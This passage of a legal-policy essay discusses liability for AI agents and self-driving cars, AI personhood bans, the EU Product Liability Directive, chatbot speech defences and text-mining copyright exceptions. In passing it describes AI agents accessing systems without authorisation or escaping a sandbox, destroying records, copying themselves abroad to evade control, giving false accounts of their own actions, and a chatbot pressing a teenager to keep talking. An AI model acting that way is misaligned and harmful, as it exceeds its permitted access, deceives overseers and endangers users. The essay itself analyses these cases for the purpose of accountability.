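The complaint alleges that OpenAI accessed the systems "knowingly". AB 316 prevents the company from blaming its model, but doesn't show that anyone at the company knew. The same difficulty arises in British law. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that the main offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person who intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised.

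### Whose speech is it?

AI firms have a second way to avoid answering for what their systems produce. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, accuses them of claiming a chatbot's output as protected speech when a state or claimant tries to hold them accountable for it, and of disowning the same output when it causes harm. For example, when a couple sued OpenAI after their sixteen-year-old son killed himself, OpenAI invoked the First Amendment in its formal answer, where it also argued that it offers ChatGPT "as is" and that the boy had got around its safeguards.

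Schneier also cites xAI and Google. Elon Musk's xAI told a federal court in Colorado in 2026 that the outputs of its chatbot, Grok, are protected speech. But when Grok praised Hitler in 2025, the company blamed a code update that it said was independent of the model, and the apology appeared under Grok's name. Google told American courts for two decades that its search results were its own opinion, but when Wolf River Electric sued over an AI Overview, Google said that the system had merely summarised the web. Schneier calls what the industry wants "agency without accountability" and thinks that words no person chose are a product for which the company should answer.

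The firms have a good reply about free speech, because listeners have rights too. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail, not those of the foreign governments sending it. If a state forbade chatbots to criticise its governor, users would lose something that the First Amendment protects, even though nobody at the company had written the criticism. A firm can therefore say without contradiction that it didn't choose the words and that the state may not suppress them, just as a bookseller could about a novel she hasn't read.

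Listeners' rights don't amount to immunity, though. Schneier mentions a young woman whom Massachusetts convicted of manslaughter in 2017 for urging her boyfriend to kill himself. Her messages were clearly human speech. A court could likewise accept that a chatbot's output is speech and still hold its developer liable for some of it.

The firms can also defend the inconsistency itself. US federal rules let defendants raise as many defences as they have, even inconsistent ones. A man accused of breaking a neighbour's lawnmower may argue both that he never borrowed it and that it was already broken when he did. The rule exists because defendants have to respond before the court has established the facts, and it would be harsh to make them rely on one argument. OpenAI's answer was ordinary in this respect, and a newspaper defending a human columnist might plead the same way.

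A defendant may make both arguments in one case, but the court will choose between them. The risk is that a firm persuades one court that Grok's words are the firm's own expression and another that they aren't the firm's words at all. American courts can sometimes prevent this by holding a party to a position on which it has already won. In most of Schneier's examples, firms have made arguments but not won on them, so his phrase describes their requests better than it describes court rulings.

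### Employers, insurers and legal status

Employer-style liability would remove the difference between Moffatt's chatbot and a human clerk. A firm would pay for its agent's wrongs as it pays for those of its staff, however careful it had been. Since the agent owes no duties, courts would need the human-comparison test to decide whether it had done anything wrong. They would also have to decide which acts fall within its work. Employers usually pay when an employee does her job in a forbidden way, but not when she pursues some purpose of her own. A firm will be tempted to argue that any surprising act by its agent fell outside its work in the same way, which would in effect revive the autonomy defence.

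It is also often unclear who the employer is. A dentist may rent a booking agent from a software firm that built it on another company's model. She tells the agent what to do, but she can't change how the model behaves or negotiate with its developer. If she alone has to pay, the developer has less reason to fix the model. The law would have to let her recover the money from the software firm and the developer, or let patients sue them directly.

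*Operational Agency* describes a Roman precedent. Slaves had no legal personhood, but some managed a fund, the *peculium*, and did business with it. The master was fully liable to creditors if the slave had acted on his orders, and otherwise only up to the value of the fund. A modern version might limit a user's liability to the agent's budget. That could be fair to merchants, who can ask about the budget before dealing with the agent, but not to strangers, who never agreed to the risk. If an agent with a $500 budget destroys a stranger's records and restoring them costs $40,000, the stranger would have to pay the remaining $39,500.

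Employer-style liability also fails if the employer can't pay or doesn't exist. Compulsory insurance deals with the first problem, as it does for motorists. It requires insurers that can estimate the risk and someone to check that each agent is covered. The risk is hard to estimate when firms share a model. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 10,000 firms each pay $1,200 a year for cover. If 1% of them have a $100,000 loss in a normal year, the insurer collects $12 million and pays out $10 million. If one flaw in a model they all use causes the same loss at 30% of the firms, the insurer owes $300 million. It would need reinsurance, a cap on claims or help from the state.

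Agents that nobody owns are a harder problem. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (2026), P.A. Lopez, the founder of the AI Rights Institute, accepts that corporate liability can work but points out that it doesn't cover ownerless agents. Lopez proposes a credit system for AI. A register of agents could serve a similar purpose, but registration works for cars partly because a police officer can see a car with no number plate. An AI agent can copy itself to a computer in another country. For a register to work, banks, cloud providers and large websites would therefore have to turn away unregistered agents. This might keep an ownerless agent from renting computers or moving money legally, but it would do little against one that steals what it needs.

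Limited legal status would let a victim sue the AI system itself. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could help the legal system hold them accountable. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that an agent with goals needs money or computing power to pursue them, so a court could influence it, whether or not it is conscious, by threatening to take these away.

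Making the agent itself liable would help victims only if it had enough assets to pay them and kept the same legal identity when copied. Without that shared identity, it could move its money to a copy before the judgment. Firms could also abuse the rule by giving an agent $1,000 and all the dangerous work, then telling victims to sue the agent. Businesses already use thinly funded subsidiaries this way. An airline would also be right to argue that its chatbot is responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal rejected in Moffatt.

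When an AI agent has an owner, the best default is to hold the owner liable for its acts, as employers are for their employees' acts, and to require insurance where owners often can't pay damages. The case for giving agents legal status is strongest when they have no owner, but those agents are also the least likely to be brought to court.

### States that rule out AI personhood

Four US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Legislators have introduced such bills in 12 states altogether, according to AI Frontiers. Ohio is considering one, but Trau reported in November that the state was unlikely to pass AI rules this year (*Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026).

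The early laws had little to do with chatbots. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes the Idaho and Utah statutes as a backlash against efforts to grant personhood to nature, animals and sentient AI. Newer, more specific bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would declare AI systems non-sentient and list things they can't do, such as marry, own property or bear responsibility for a harm.

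These laws change little for now, since AI systems had no legal personality to lose. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI systems as legal persons. That prevents a company from using an AI "person" as a shield, but the laws don't specify who must be responsible instead. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* similarly argues that a ban doesn't sharpen corporate accountability and might discourage later lawmakers from working out who should pay. AB 316 is better on this point because it removes the excuse directly, without needing a theory of what AI is.

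Tennessee's law provides that a "person" in the state's code doesn't include AI, a computer program or any type of machine, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). An AI system therefore can't commit an offence that only a "person" can commit. This was probably already true, but to impose duties on AI agents themselves, Tennessee would now have to amend its code or write offences specifically for machines.

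### Which duties replace a missing sanction?

Lawmakers who can't punish a machine may instead require firms to keep logs, name a responsible person or report incidents. Under the three-question test, such a duty is easiest to justify if it does something that ordinary sanctions on people would have done.

When no person chose the act, investigators often rely on logs. After an accident, they can question an employee under oath, and she can be prosecuted if she lies. An AI agent can't testify in that sense, and its account of what it did may be false. Farrar quotes Weinstock's warning that an agent may divide a task among thousands of others, so that no human can easily reconstruct what happened. A rule can require logs wherever there is no reliable witness, without mentioning AI. Airliners carry flight recorders even though people fly them, because the pilots may not survive a crash. An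 agent's log should record what it did, not just its explanation. Logging an agent is also less intrusive than recording everything a human clerk does all day, which is another reason not to impose the same duty on people.

A named responsible person can replace the estate agent who was afraid of losing her licence. This works only if that person can stop the system and faces a penalty for their own failures. Someone who is named but can't stop the system is only a scapegoat. British banking rules already make senior managers personally answerable for parts of a bank's business, whether people or software do the work, so this duty needn't be specific to machines either. Naming someone adds nothing when a sole trader uses an AI agent, because it is already clear who is to blame.

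Incident reports are useful mainly when outsiders wouldn't otherwise learn of the incident. A passenger who was promised a refund and didn't get it already knows and can sue, so a report to a regulator would mostly add to a sanction that works. If personal data leaks, existing laws often require a report no matter who or what caused the leak, and HSF Kramer warns firms to expect several reporting deadlines at once after an incident involving an AI agent. Another duty to report the leak would mostly add paperwork.

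When an agent does something dangerous and only the developer notices, nobody else knows to sue, and other copies of the model may do the same thing. Yet the AI transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report an event only if it counts as a "critical safety incident". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the event must kill or injure more than 50 people, do $1 billion in damage, or involve deception that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The public would usually learn of a disaster that killed more than 50 people without a report, but most of the near misses it would not otherwise hear about fall below the threshold.

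## Accidents: negligence for people, product liability for machines

A cyclist swerves around a pothole at dusk, and a car hits her, breaking her leg. If a person was driving, she can generally recover damages in the United States only if he was negligent, which depends on facts such as how fast he was going and whether he was looking at his phone. If a reasonable driver would have hit her too, the driver owes her nothing.

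Someone injured by a car that was driving itself has no careless driver to sue, so she will probably sue the manufacturer for selling a defective product. In that lawsuit, the last two seconds before the crash matter less than choices engineers made years earlier, such as which cameras to fit.

Abbott (2018) argues in *The Reasonable Computer* that accident law is biased against machines because it judges people by negligence and machines by strict liability. The law does apply strict liability to manufacturing defects. If a factory worker left a sensor cable loose, the maker has to pay for the resulting crash however good its inspections were. But every copy of a car's driving software is the same, so most of its mistakes will be design mistakes, and US law on design is less strict than the term "strict liability" suggests.

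Many US courts use a risk-utility test, considering whether a reasonable alternative design would have made the product safer at an acceptable cost. Suppose each car will cause $20,000 of crash damage over its lifetime and a better night camera costs $400. Leaving the camera out looks like a defect if it would prevent 5% of the damage, saving $1,000 per car, but the maker can reasonably omit it if it would prevent only 1%, saving $200. Judges make a similar calculation to decide whether a person was careless. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, a US appeals court weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability and severity of the harm. Design-defect law therefore often amounts to a negligence test of the engineers' decisions instead of the driver's.

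It can also be harder on the victim. A witness can testify that a driver ran a red light, but the cyclist may need expensive experts to show that the software had a better alternative. Peck, in the *Hastings Law Journal*, predicts that courts will soon drop this requirement because it makes no sense to ask a claimant to examine and improve on millions of lines of code. California's AB 316 stops the maker from blaming the software's autonomy, but the cyclist still has to prove the defect.

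*Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) works through various accident scenarios and concludes that manufacturers are right to be concerned about their liability. One reason is the size of awards. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a crash that killed a young woman while the company's driver-assistance system was on. The driver had looked away to find a phone he had dropped, and the jury put two-thirds of the blame on him. But $200 million of the award against Tesla was punitive damages, which a merely careless motorist rarely faces.

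### How the safer driver can pay more

An invented example shows when the difference in liability would matter. Suppose that self-driving cars and human drivers each cover 100 million miles, and that every crash injures someone outside the car and costs that person $200,000. The self-driving cars cause 50 crashes, and the human drivers cause 150, 30 of them through negligence. Suppose also that the makers of self-driving cars must pay for every crash their cars cause. This rule is stricter than present US law, which requires a defect, but many people have it in mind when they call product liability strict.

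| | Machine, cents per mile | Human, cents per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Harm caused | 10 | 30 |
| Strict liability for machines, negligence for humans | 10 | 6 |
| Strict liability for both | 10 | 30 |
| Negligence for both, with no careless machine crash | 0 | 6 |

A taxi firm choosing between a human driver and a machine would save 4 cents a mile in liability by picking the human, who does three times as much harm. Under either of the equal rules, the less harmful driver would have the lower liability. But under negligence for both, the machines' victims would bear $10 million of losses themselves, and nobody deciding whether to send a car out would have to take that harm into account.

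The result depends heavily on the assumption that only a fifth of the human crashes are negligent. If more than a third were, the humans would pay more than the machines even under the mixed rule. Abbott cites a government figure that 94% of crashes involve human error, and if drivers paid for all of those, they would pay 28 cents a mile. But not every error is negligent, since a reasonable driver sometimes misjudges a gap, and many victims never claim.

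In general, strict liability makes the machine more expensive than a human driver only if the ratio of its crash rate to the human rate is higher than the share of human crashes that drivers pay for. So the problem shrinks as machines improve. If the machines in the example caused 20 crashes instead of 50, their liability would cost 4 cents a mile, less than that of the human drivers, with no change in the law.

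### Shavell on driving too much

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has argued for decades that negligence has a flaw even when courts apply it perfectly. A driver who always takes reasonable care never has to pay for the accidents she causes, so she has no reason to consider how much she drives. Shavell points out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that she will go for a drive on a whim even though each mile puts pedestrians at some risk.

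In the example above, the 120 human crashes that involve no negligence cost victims $24 million, or 24 cents a mile. A careful driver's ten-mile trip therefore costs other people an average of $2.40. If the trip is worth only $1 to her after petrol, it does more harm than good, but she will still take it. Under strict liability she would have to count the $2.40. Taxi firms would add it to their fares, and people would take fewer taxis.

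Pedestrians also choose how much to walk, which complicates this. If drivers compensate every careful pedestrian they hit, pedestrians have less reason to stay away from busy roads. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the harm and on how careful each side was can give both sides the right incentives, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which activity is more important to reduce, and between driving and walking, it is surely driving.

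US courts nevertheless exempt drivers from strict liability because driving is common. They generally impose strict liability only on activities that are both very dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, calls it a serious mistake to require that the activity be uncommon, since a danger does more damage when many people create it. He traces the requirement to the advisers who drafted an influential summary of US tort law in 1938, and finds no other country that limits strict liability in this way. He would make drivers strictly liable to pedestrians and cyclists, but not to each other.

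Some countries already come close to strict liability for human driving. In Germany the keeper of a car is normally liable to a pedestrian it injures, whether or not the driver was careless, and a French law of 1985 compensates injured pedestrians almost automatically. About 150 million people live in those two countries, so the idea is not radical. These rules also mean that replacing a driver with software changes much less for a French pedestrian than for an American one.

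A different problem arises when two self-driving cars collide, because liability may not make either side bear the full cost of the crash. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, imagines a crash in which two people each lose $25,000, for a total cost to society of $50,000. If each has to compensate the other, each pays $25,000 and receives $25,000, so each still bears a loss of only $25,000, just as they would with no liability. Making the manufacturers liable doesn't help, because they pass the cost on to their customers, who also receive the compensation.

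His solution is for each side to pay the damages to the state. Each person then bears their own loss and pays for the other's, which comes to the full $50,000. The arithmetic is sound, but victims would have to rely on their own insurance, and voters might find it strange for the state to make money from a crash. The cyclist's case doesn't need this remedy, because she isn't a customer of the company that compensates her.

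### Negligence for machines that are safer than people

Abbott compares three accidents on a building site. In the first, a crane operator misjudges the spot and drops a steel frame on a passer-by. In the second, a crane tips over during normal use. In the third, an unmanned crane run by a computer misjudges the spot and drops the frame. The law treats the third accident like the second, as a product defect. Abbott thinks negligence should apply, as it does to the first, because the computer is doing the operator's job and has made the same mistake.

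He therefore proposes that a manufacturer that can show its machine is safer on average than a person should be liable only for negligence. The court would ask whether a reasonable person would have done what the machine did, without examining the machine's design. The manufacturer would still pay any damages. If it predicted one death per 200 million miles and its cars turned out to cause one per 50 million, the manufacturer would again be strictly liable.

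His main argument is that replacing bad drivers with computers saves more lives than improving computers that already drive well. Suppose a person and a computer each drive 10 billion miles, and that the person kills someone every 100 million miles and the computer every billion. Together they cause 110 deaths. Making the computer ten times safer would reduce the total to 101, while replacing the person with a second computer would reduce it to 20. So he is willing to weaken manufacturers' incentive to make small improvements if that leads computers to replace more human drivers.

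This is a strong argument for replacing human drivers, but a weaker one for negligence. In the table above, negligence for both gives the machine an advantage of 6 cents a mile, while strict liability for both gives it 20 cents and also compensates everyone it hits. If the aim is to get safer cars on the road, raising the standard for people works better than lowering it for machines. Abbott could reply, and may well be right, that his reform is easier to pass because few American politicians would want to tell careful motorists that they must pay for every pedestrian they hit.

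The proposal would also help some victims more than it first appears to. He writes that strict liability is easier to establish than negligence. That is true of the loose cable but doubtful for software design. If a driverless car runs a red light and hits the cyclist, she could win under his test without proposing better code, by showing that no careful driver would have run the light.

A harder case is a machine that is safe overall but bad at one thing. Abbott imagines self-driving cars that avoid most collisions but hit white cars unusually often, and he would still judge them by negligence because there would be fewer crashes in total. This is easy to accept for white cars, but much less so if the software were bad at recognising wheelchairs, since every copy would endanger the same people. His test would still give many of them a claim, because a careful human driver would have seen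 the wheelchair, but only after they had been hurt.

Some tort scholars defend stricter liability for machines on moral grounds. They argue that we owe the people around us real attention, and that someone who relies on a device for that attention has failed them if the device can't perceive or respond as a person would, even if the choice was reasonable. This may accurately describe what is wrong with leaving a dying relative in the care of a robot, but it is less convincing on a road, where a pedestrian mostly wants not to be hit. Abbott says it makes no difference to a victim whether a person or a computer ran him over.

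Eventually he would reverse the comparison and judge people by what a computer would have done. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of someone driving at 40 miles an hour, and the driver can't stop in time. If the same model of car under automated control would have stopped in 100 feet, the driver would be liable however hard she tried. He admits that this would be too harsh while automated cars are scarce or expensive. Once they are common, people could still drive, but at their own risk. His conclusion is close to Shavell's view of human drivers, though his argument for it is longer.

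A more drastic option is to take these crashes out of ordinary tort law. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* proposes a new system of manufacturer responsibility and compares the change to the introduction of workers' compensation for injuries at work. The cyclist would no longer have to argue about defects, but the system would still need a rule for crashes between automated cars and human drivers.

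### Are the machines safer?

Abbott's proposal applies only to machines that are safer than people, and in 2018 he thought self-driving cars already were. He noted that human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, while Tesla had reported one death in about 130 million miles on its Autopilot system. That was very weak evidence, because a system exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had a 63% chance of causing at most one death over that distance, and a system twice as deadly would have had a 27% chance. Autopilot also had a human supervisor, whose interventions would have made the software look safer than it was.

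Traffic deaths are so rare that self-driving cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that they were safer than human drivers. Researchers therefore mostly count injuries, airbag deployments and insurance claims, which are much more common.

Since June 2021 the US road safety agency has required companies that make or operate automated cars to report crashes, which makes those crashes easier to count. It loosened the order in 2025 but kept the basic duty. California's notices of noncompliance can also record dangerous driving that didn't end in a crash. Motorists don't have to report their crashes to a federal agency, but one motorist's crash shows little about how anyone else will drive. Companies report minor scrapes that people often don't, so a simple count of reports makes the machines look worse than they are.

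Kusano and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for this by comparing Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting the human rates for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries. Waymo employees did the study, and the data end in January 2025, before the company carried many paying passengers on freeways. The results therefore don't establish whether its cars are safe on freeways, where California barred them in November 2026.

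Insurance claims bear more directly on the question of who pays. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found nine property damage claims and two injury claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles. Going by Swiss Re's records, human drivers would have faced 78 and 26 over the same distance. Waymo's cars therefore drew far fewer claims, even though the law treats them as products. This doesn't prove that Waymo's total bill was lower, because a claim against a large company may cost much more than one against a motorist, as Tesla found in Miami. But it suggests that the problem in the invented example is not serious for the safest systems.

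These results cover only one company's cars. If a court accepted the evidence, they would support applying Abbott's rule to Waymo, but not to a competitor whose cars have driven a few thousand miles.

### How safe is safe enough?

A government has to decide whether to allow self-driving cars on the road before anyone can sue over one. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires them to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. British law already uses almost the same phrase for people, who commit the offence of careless driving if they drive below the standard of a competent and careful driver.

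The law sets nearly the same standard for self-driving cars and human drivers but applies it differently. A car has to meet the standard before it may drive itself, while a person who passed a test at 17 can drive for decades, often tired or distracted, and faces a penalty only if someone notices. The standard is also more demanding than the average driver's record, because the average includes drunk drivers. The stricter treatment of cars seems reasonable, since one thorough test of a driving system covers thousands of them.

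Britain also makes it easier for the machine's victims to get compensation. Under a 2018 law, if an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer must pay the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The cyclist would not have to prove a defect. She would still get nothing from a careful human driver who hit her, so Britain has something like the mixed rule in the table.

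Many people want self-driving cars to be much safer than ordinary ones. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, some for self-driving cars and others for ordinary ones. A comparison of the two groups' answers showed that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe for people to find them tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the present one.

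Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) attribute such demands largely to bias. In three studies with 4,566 participants, they found that people distrusted algorithms and considered themselves better-than-average drivers, though most people can't be much better than average. Someone who believes she is an excellent driver won't be impressed by a car that only outperforms the average driver.

Still, some of the demand is reasonable. Suppose a tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes. The other nine-tenths then crash at five-ninths of the average rate, so a car would have to be 1.8 times as safe as the average driver to match them. Passengers also have good reason to want a safety margin when most of the evidence comes from the company selling the rides, and when one bad update could affect every car at once.

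None of this gets close to a factor of a hundred, and waiting for safer machines would mean more deaths. About 35,000 people died on US roads in 2015. At that rate, machines twice as safe as people would prevent about 1,750 deaths a year if they took over a tenth of the driving. If a government insisted on machines five times as safe, those deaths would continue each year until such machines arrived. Nervous passengers can refuse to get into a driverless taxi, and should be free to, but their wish for control is a poor reason to expose pedestrians, who can't choose who drives past them, to worse drivers.

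### Software becomes a product in the EU

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), settles that software, including AI, is a product. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A car sold in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules.

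Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court has to consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. A victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but she gets more help than before.

Suppose a driverless car bought in Lithuania in 2027 hits the cyclist. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, such as the car's logs, in a form she can understand. The court has to protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. If the maker doesn't comply, the court will presume that the car was defective. It will also presume a defect if the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned,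 for example by driving through a red light in good weather.

If the evidence is still too technical, she can rely on another presumption by showing that proving her case would be excessively difficult and that a defect, or its connection to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes what she has shown to be likely. This helps her in countries such as Germany, where a judge in a civil case normally has to be convinced of a fact, and likelihood alone isn't enough. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

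A maker that still controlled the software can't escape liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if it came from an update, or from the lack of one needed for safety. Nor can it exclude liability in its terms of service. But it can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, since developers often can't explain why a model fails. Countries may depart from it, and Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude it.

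These rules apply equally to a kettle or an accounting program, so they are not machine-specific in the usual sense. But they treat people and machines differently when software takes over a service. If a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient generally has to show that the radiologist was careless. If a program misses it, the patient can rely on the new directive's disclosure rules and presumptions. Hospitals' suppliers have reason to worry about this, but it makes sense to help the patient more in the second case, because she can't question a program as she could a radiologist.

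The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, and it excludes property and data used for work. It therefore wouldn't have helped Jake Moffatt, who lost money on a plane ticket, or the German publisher that Google's AI Overviews connected with scams. It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

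In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of the remaining cases. It would have helped people who had to prove that someone was at fault for harm involving AI. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. So in the EU, a person injured by a defective AI product now has much better legal tools than one who lost a job because a deployer was careless.

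Member states must write the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and several will be late. Reed Smith reported in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

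Delay matters because a directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties. An Austrian injured by a defective program in January may have to rely on the old law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive where they can. The law firm Covington (2025) expects the changes to lead to more claims, but the first rulings will probably take years.

### Is a chatbot a product?

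US courts have to decide without a statute whether an AI app counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her fourteen-year-old son, who had talked obsessively with a chatbot on the Character.AI app before he killed himself in 2024. The company argued that its app was a service, not a product. If the judge had agreed, the mother would have lost her product liability claims but could still have argued that the company was negligent.

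In May 2025 the judge held that the app was a product for the claims about defects in its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for those about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. American courts had drawn a similar line for books. In 1991 an appeals court refused to apply product liability to a mushroom encyclopedia whose readers had picked and eaten poisonous mushrooms.

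The line is easy to apply to an age check but harder to apply to the chatbot's words. An encyclopedia's author writes each sentence, whereas a developer trains a model to respond in a certain style, perhaps one that keeps lonely users talking. If the model then begs a teenager not to log off, a lawyer could call the plea expression or the predictable result of a design choice, and both descriptions seem accurate. It is probably better to ask whether the developer could have changed the behaviour across many conversations without suppressing any particular idea. A rule that makes the chatbot stop pretending to be human in a crisis would pass that test.

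Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Other judges are free to disagree with it.

The EU now calls all software a product, but it still faces the problem because the new directive's preamble says that information is not a product. The EU's highest court had already taken that view in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gives the same advice, a European judge will have to decide whether the chatbot is more like the newspaper or a faulty medical device.

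Two US senators, the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It would give claimants a clearer basis for suing than *Garcia* did, although they would still have to prove that a defect caused the harm.

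A single legal category may not suit everything that AI systems do. In an abstract posted by Robinette, Ken Abraham and Cathy Sharkey argue that different uses and harms call for negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation. A driverless car hitting a cyclist is very different from a chatbot giving a teenager bad advice, and a developer can test for the first kind of failure much more easily.

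If legislators do want one category, the EU's is better drawn than the senators'. The main reason to treat a chatbot as a product is that a company designs it once and supplies it to many people, who can't inspect it. The same is true of a badly written dosage calculator that uses no AI, and the people it harms deserve the same help.

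## Data-mining exceptions: why machine reading needs permission

When software replaces a driver, product law largely takes over from the law of negligence. Copyright law, by contrast, applies to both human readers and software, but normally only the software does something the law restricts. Copyright gives authors control over copying their work, not over reading it. Someone who reads a novel from the library makes no copy of it. A program has to store a copy of the text before it can analyse it, so whoever runs the program needs the owner's permission or a legal exception.

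Infopaq, a Danish firm, monitored newspapers for its customers. An employee with a list of search words could have read the papers and noted the relevant pages without copying anything. Infopaq instead scanned the pages, converted them to text and printed each search word with the five words on either side. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing even these 11 words could infringe copyright if they expressed the author's own intellectual creation.

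Human readers make some copies too, since a computer has to store a web page briefly to display it. EU law allows temporary copies that are an essential part of a technical process and have no economic value of their own. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2014 that this covers ordinary browsing. Developers' copies rarely qualify, because a developer typically keeps the text for months while training and testing models, and the collection has economic value of its own.

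The asymmetry therefore comes from a technical step, and no legislature had to decide that machines should read less than people. It also fits the purpose of copyright rather badly. If that purpose is to let authors earn money from their readers, a copy that nobody reads usually does them little harm. Several countries have therefore adopted text and data mining exceptions, which by statute allow protected works to be copied so that software can analyse them.

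### Permission to copy in four legal systems

Suppose a start-up wants to find out which dishes are becoming popular by analysing two million restaurant reviews on public websites. In all of the places below, it could pay people to read the reviews and keep a tally without anyone's permission. If it uses software, whether it needs permission depends on where it copies the reviews.

| Rule | Who may copy, and why | Main conditions | Can the owner refuse? |
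|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2019/790, Article 3 | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, for scientific research | Lawful access, secure storage | No |
| EU Directive 2019/790, Article 4 | Anyone, for any data mining | Lawful access, no keeping copies longer than the mining requires | Yes |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone, if the purpose isn't to enjoy the work | No unreasonable harm to the owner's interests | Not directly |
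| Singapore, section 244 | Anyone, for computational data analysis | Lawful access, no other use, little sharing | No |
| UK, section 29A | Anyone with lawful access, for non-commercial research | Acknowledgement where practical, no passing on of copies | No |

The start-up isn't a research organisation, so in the EU it would have to rely on Article 4, which lets it copy the reviews for profit unless the websites have reserved their rights. The directive defines text and data mining as an "automated analytical technique", so the permission is only for people who use machines, and the human readers don't need it.

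Since a 2018 reform, Japan has allowed people to use a work in any way necessary if they don't intend to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses, or to help someone else enjoy them. The start-up would qualify because it wants statistics. So would an engineer who photocopies a magazine to test a photocopier, so the exception isn't limited to machine reading. Of the four systems, Japan's comes closest to identifying what matters, which is that nobody is using the copy as a reader would.

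That property is harder to identify in generative AI, because a developer may want its model to produce something that people will enjoy. Under 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, a developer that trains a model specifically to reproduce the creative expression in certain works has enjoyment as one of its purposes and can't use the exception. The guidance also treats copying as potentially harmful if a developer gets around a block on its bots and the site's owner seems likely to sell the same material as a dataset.

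Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 gives the start-up the most freedom. The start-up can copy the reviews even if the websites' terms of use prohibit data mining, because the Act makes such terms void. It can't get around a paywall, and it can't give the copies to anyone except to verify its results or to collaborate on the research. The Act expressly covers using works as examples to improve a computer program, and illustrates this with a program that learns to recognise images.

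In Britain the start-up would need a licence because its research is commercial. In 2024 the government proposed allowing mining for any purpose unless the owner opted out, roughly as the EU does. Musicians, writers and others objected, and since 18 March 2026 this has no longer been the government's preferred option. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter of 13 October, the chair of the culture committee complained that ministers still hadn't said what they would do instead, and asked which of them was responsible for the subject.

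A British ban has limited effect because a developer can make its copies in Singapore. Getty Images sued Stability AI, which develops an image generator, in London, but dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

### A page that people may read and software may not

The EU's opt-out is the clearest machine-specific rule in copyright. Software would otherwise need permission to mine a text because mining involves copying, which ordinary reading does not. Article 4 removes this difference by permitting the copying, but each owner can restore it by opting out. A newspaper can therefore put an article on the open web, where anyone may read it, take notes and use the facts in a business plan, and still forbid software to do the same.

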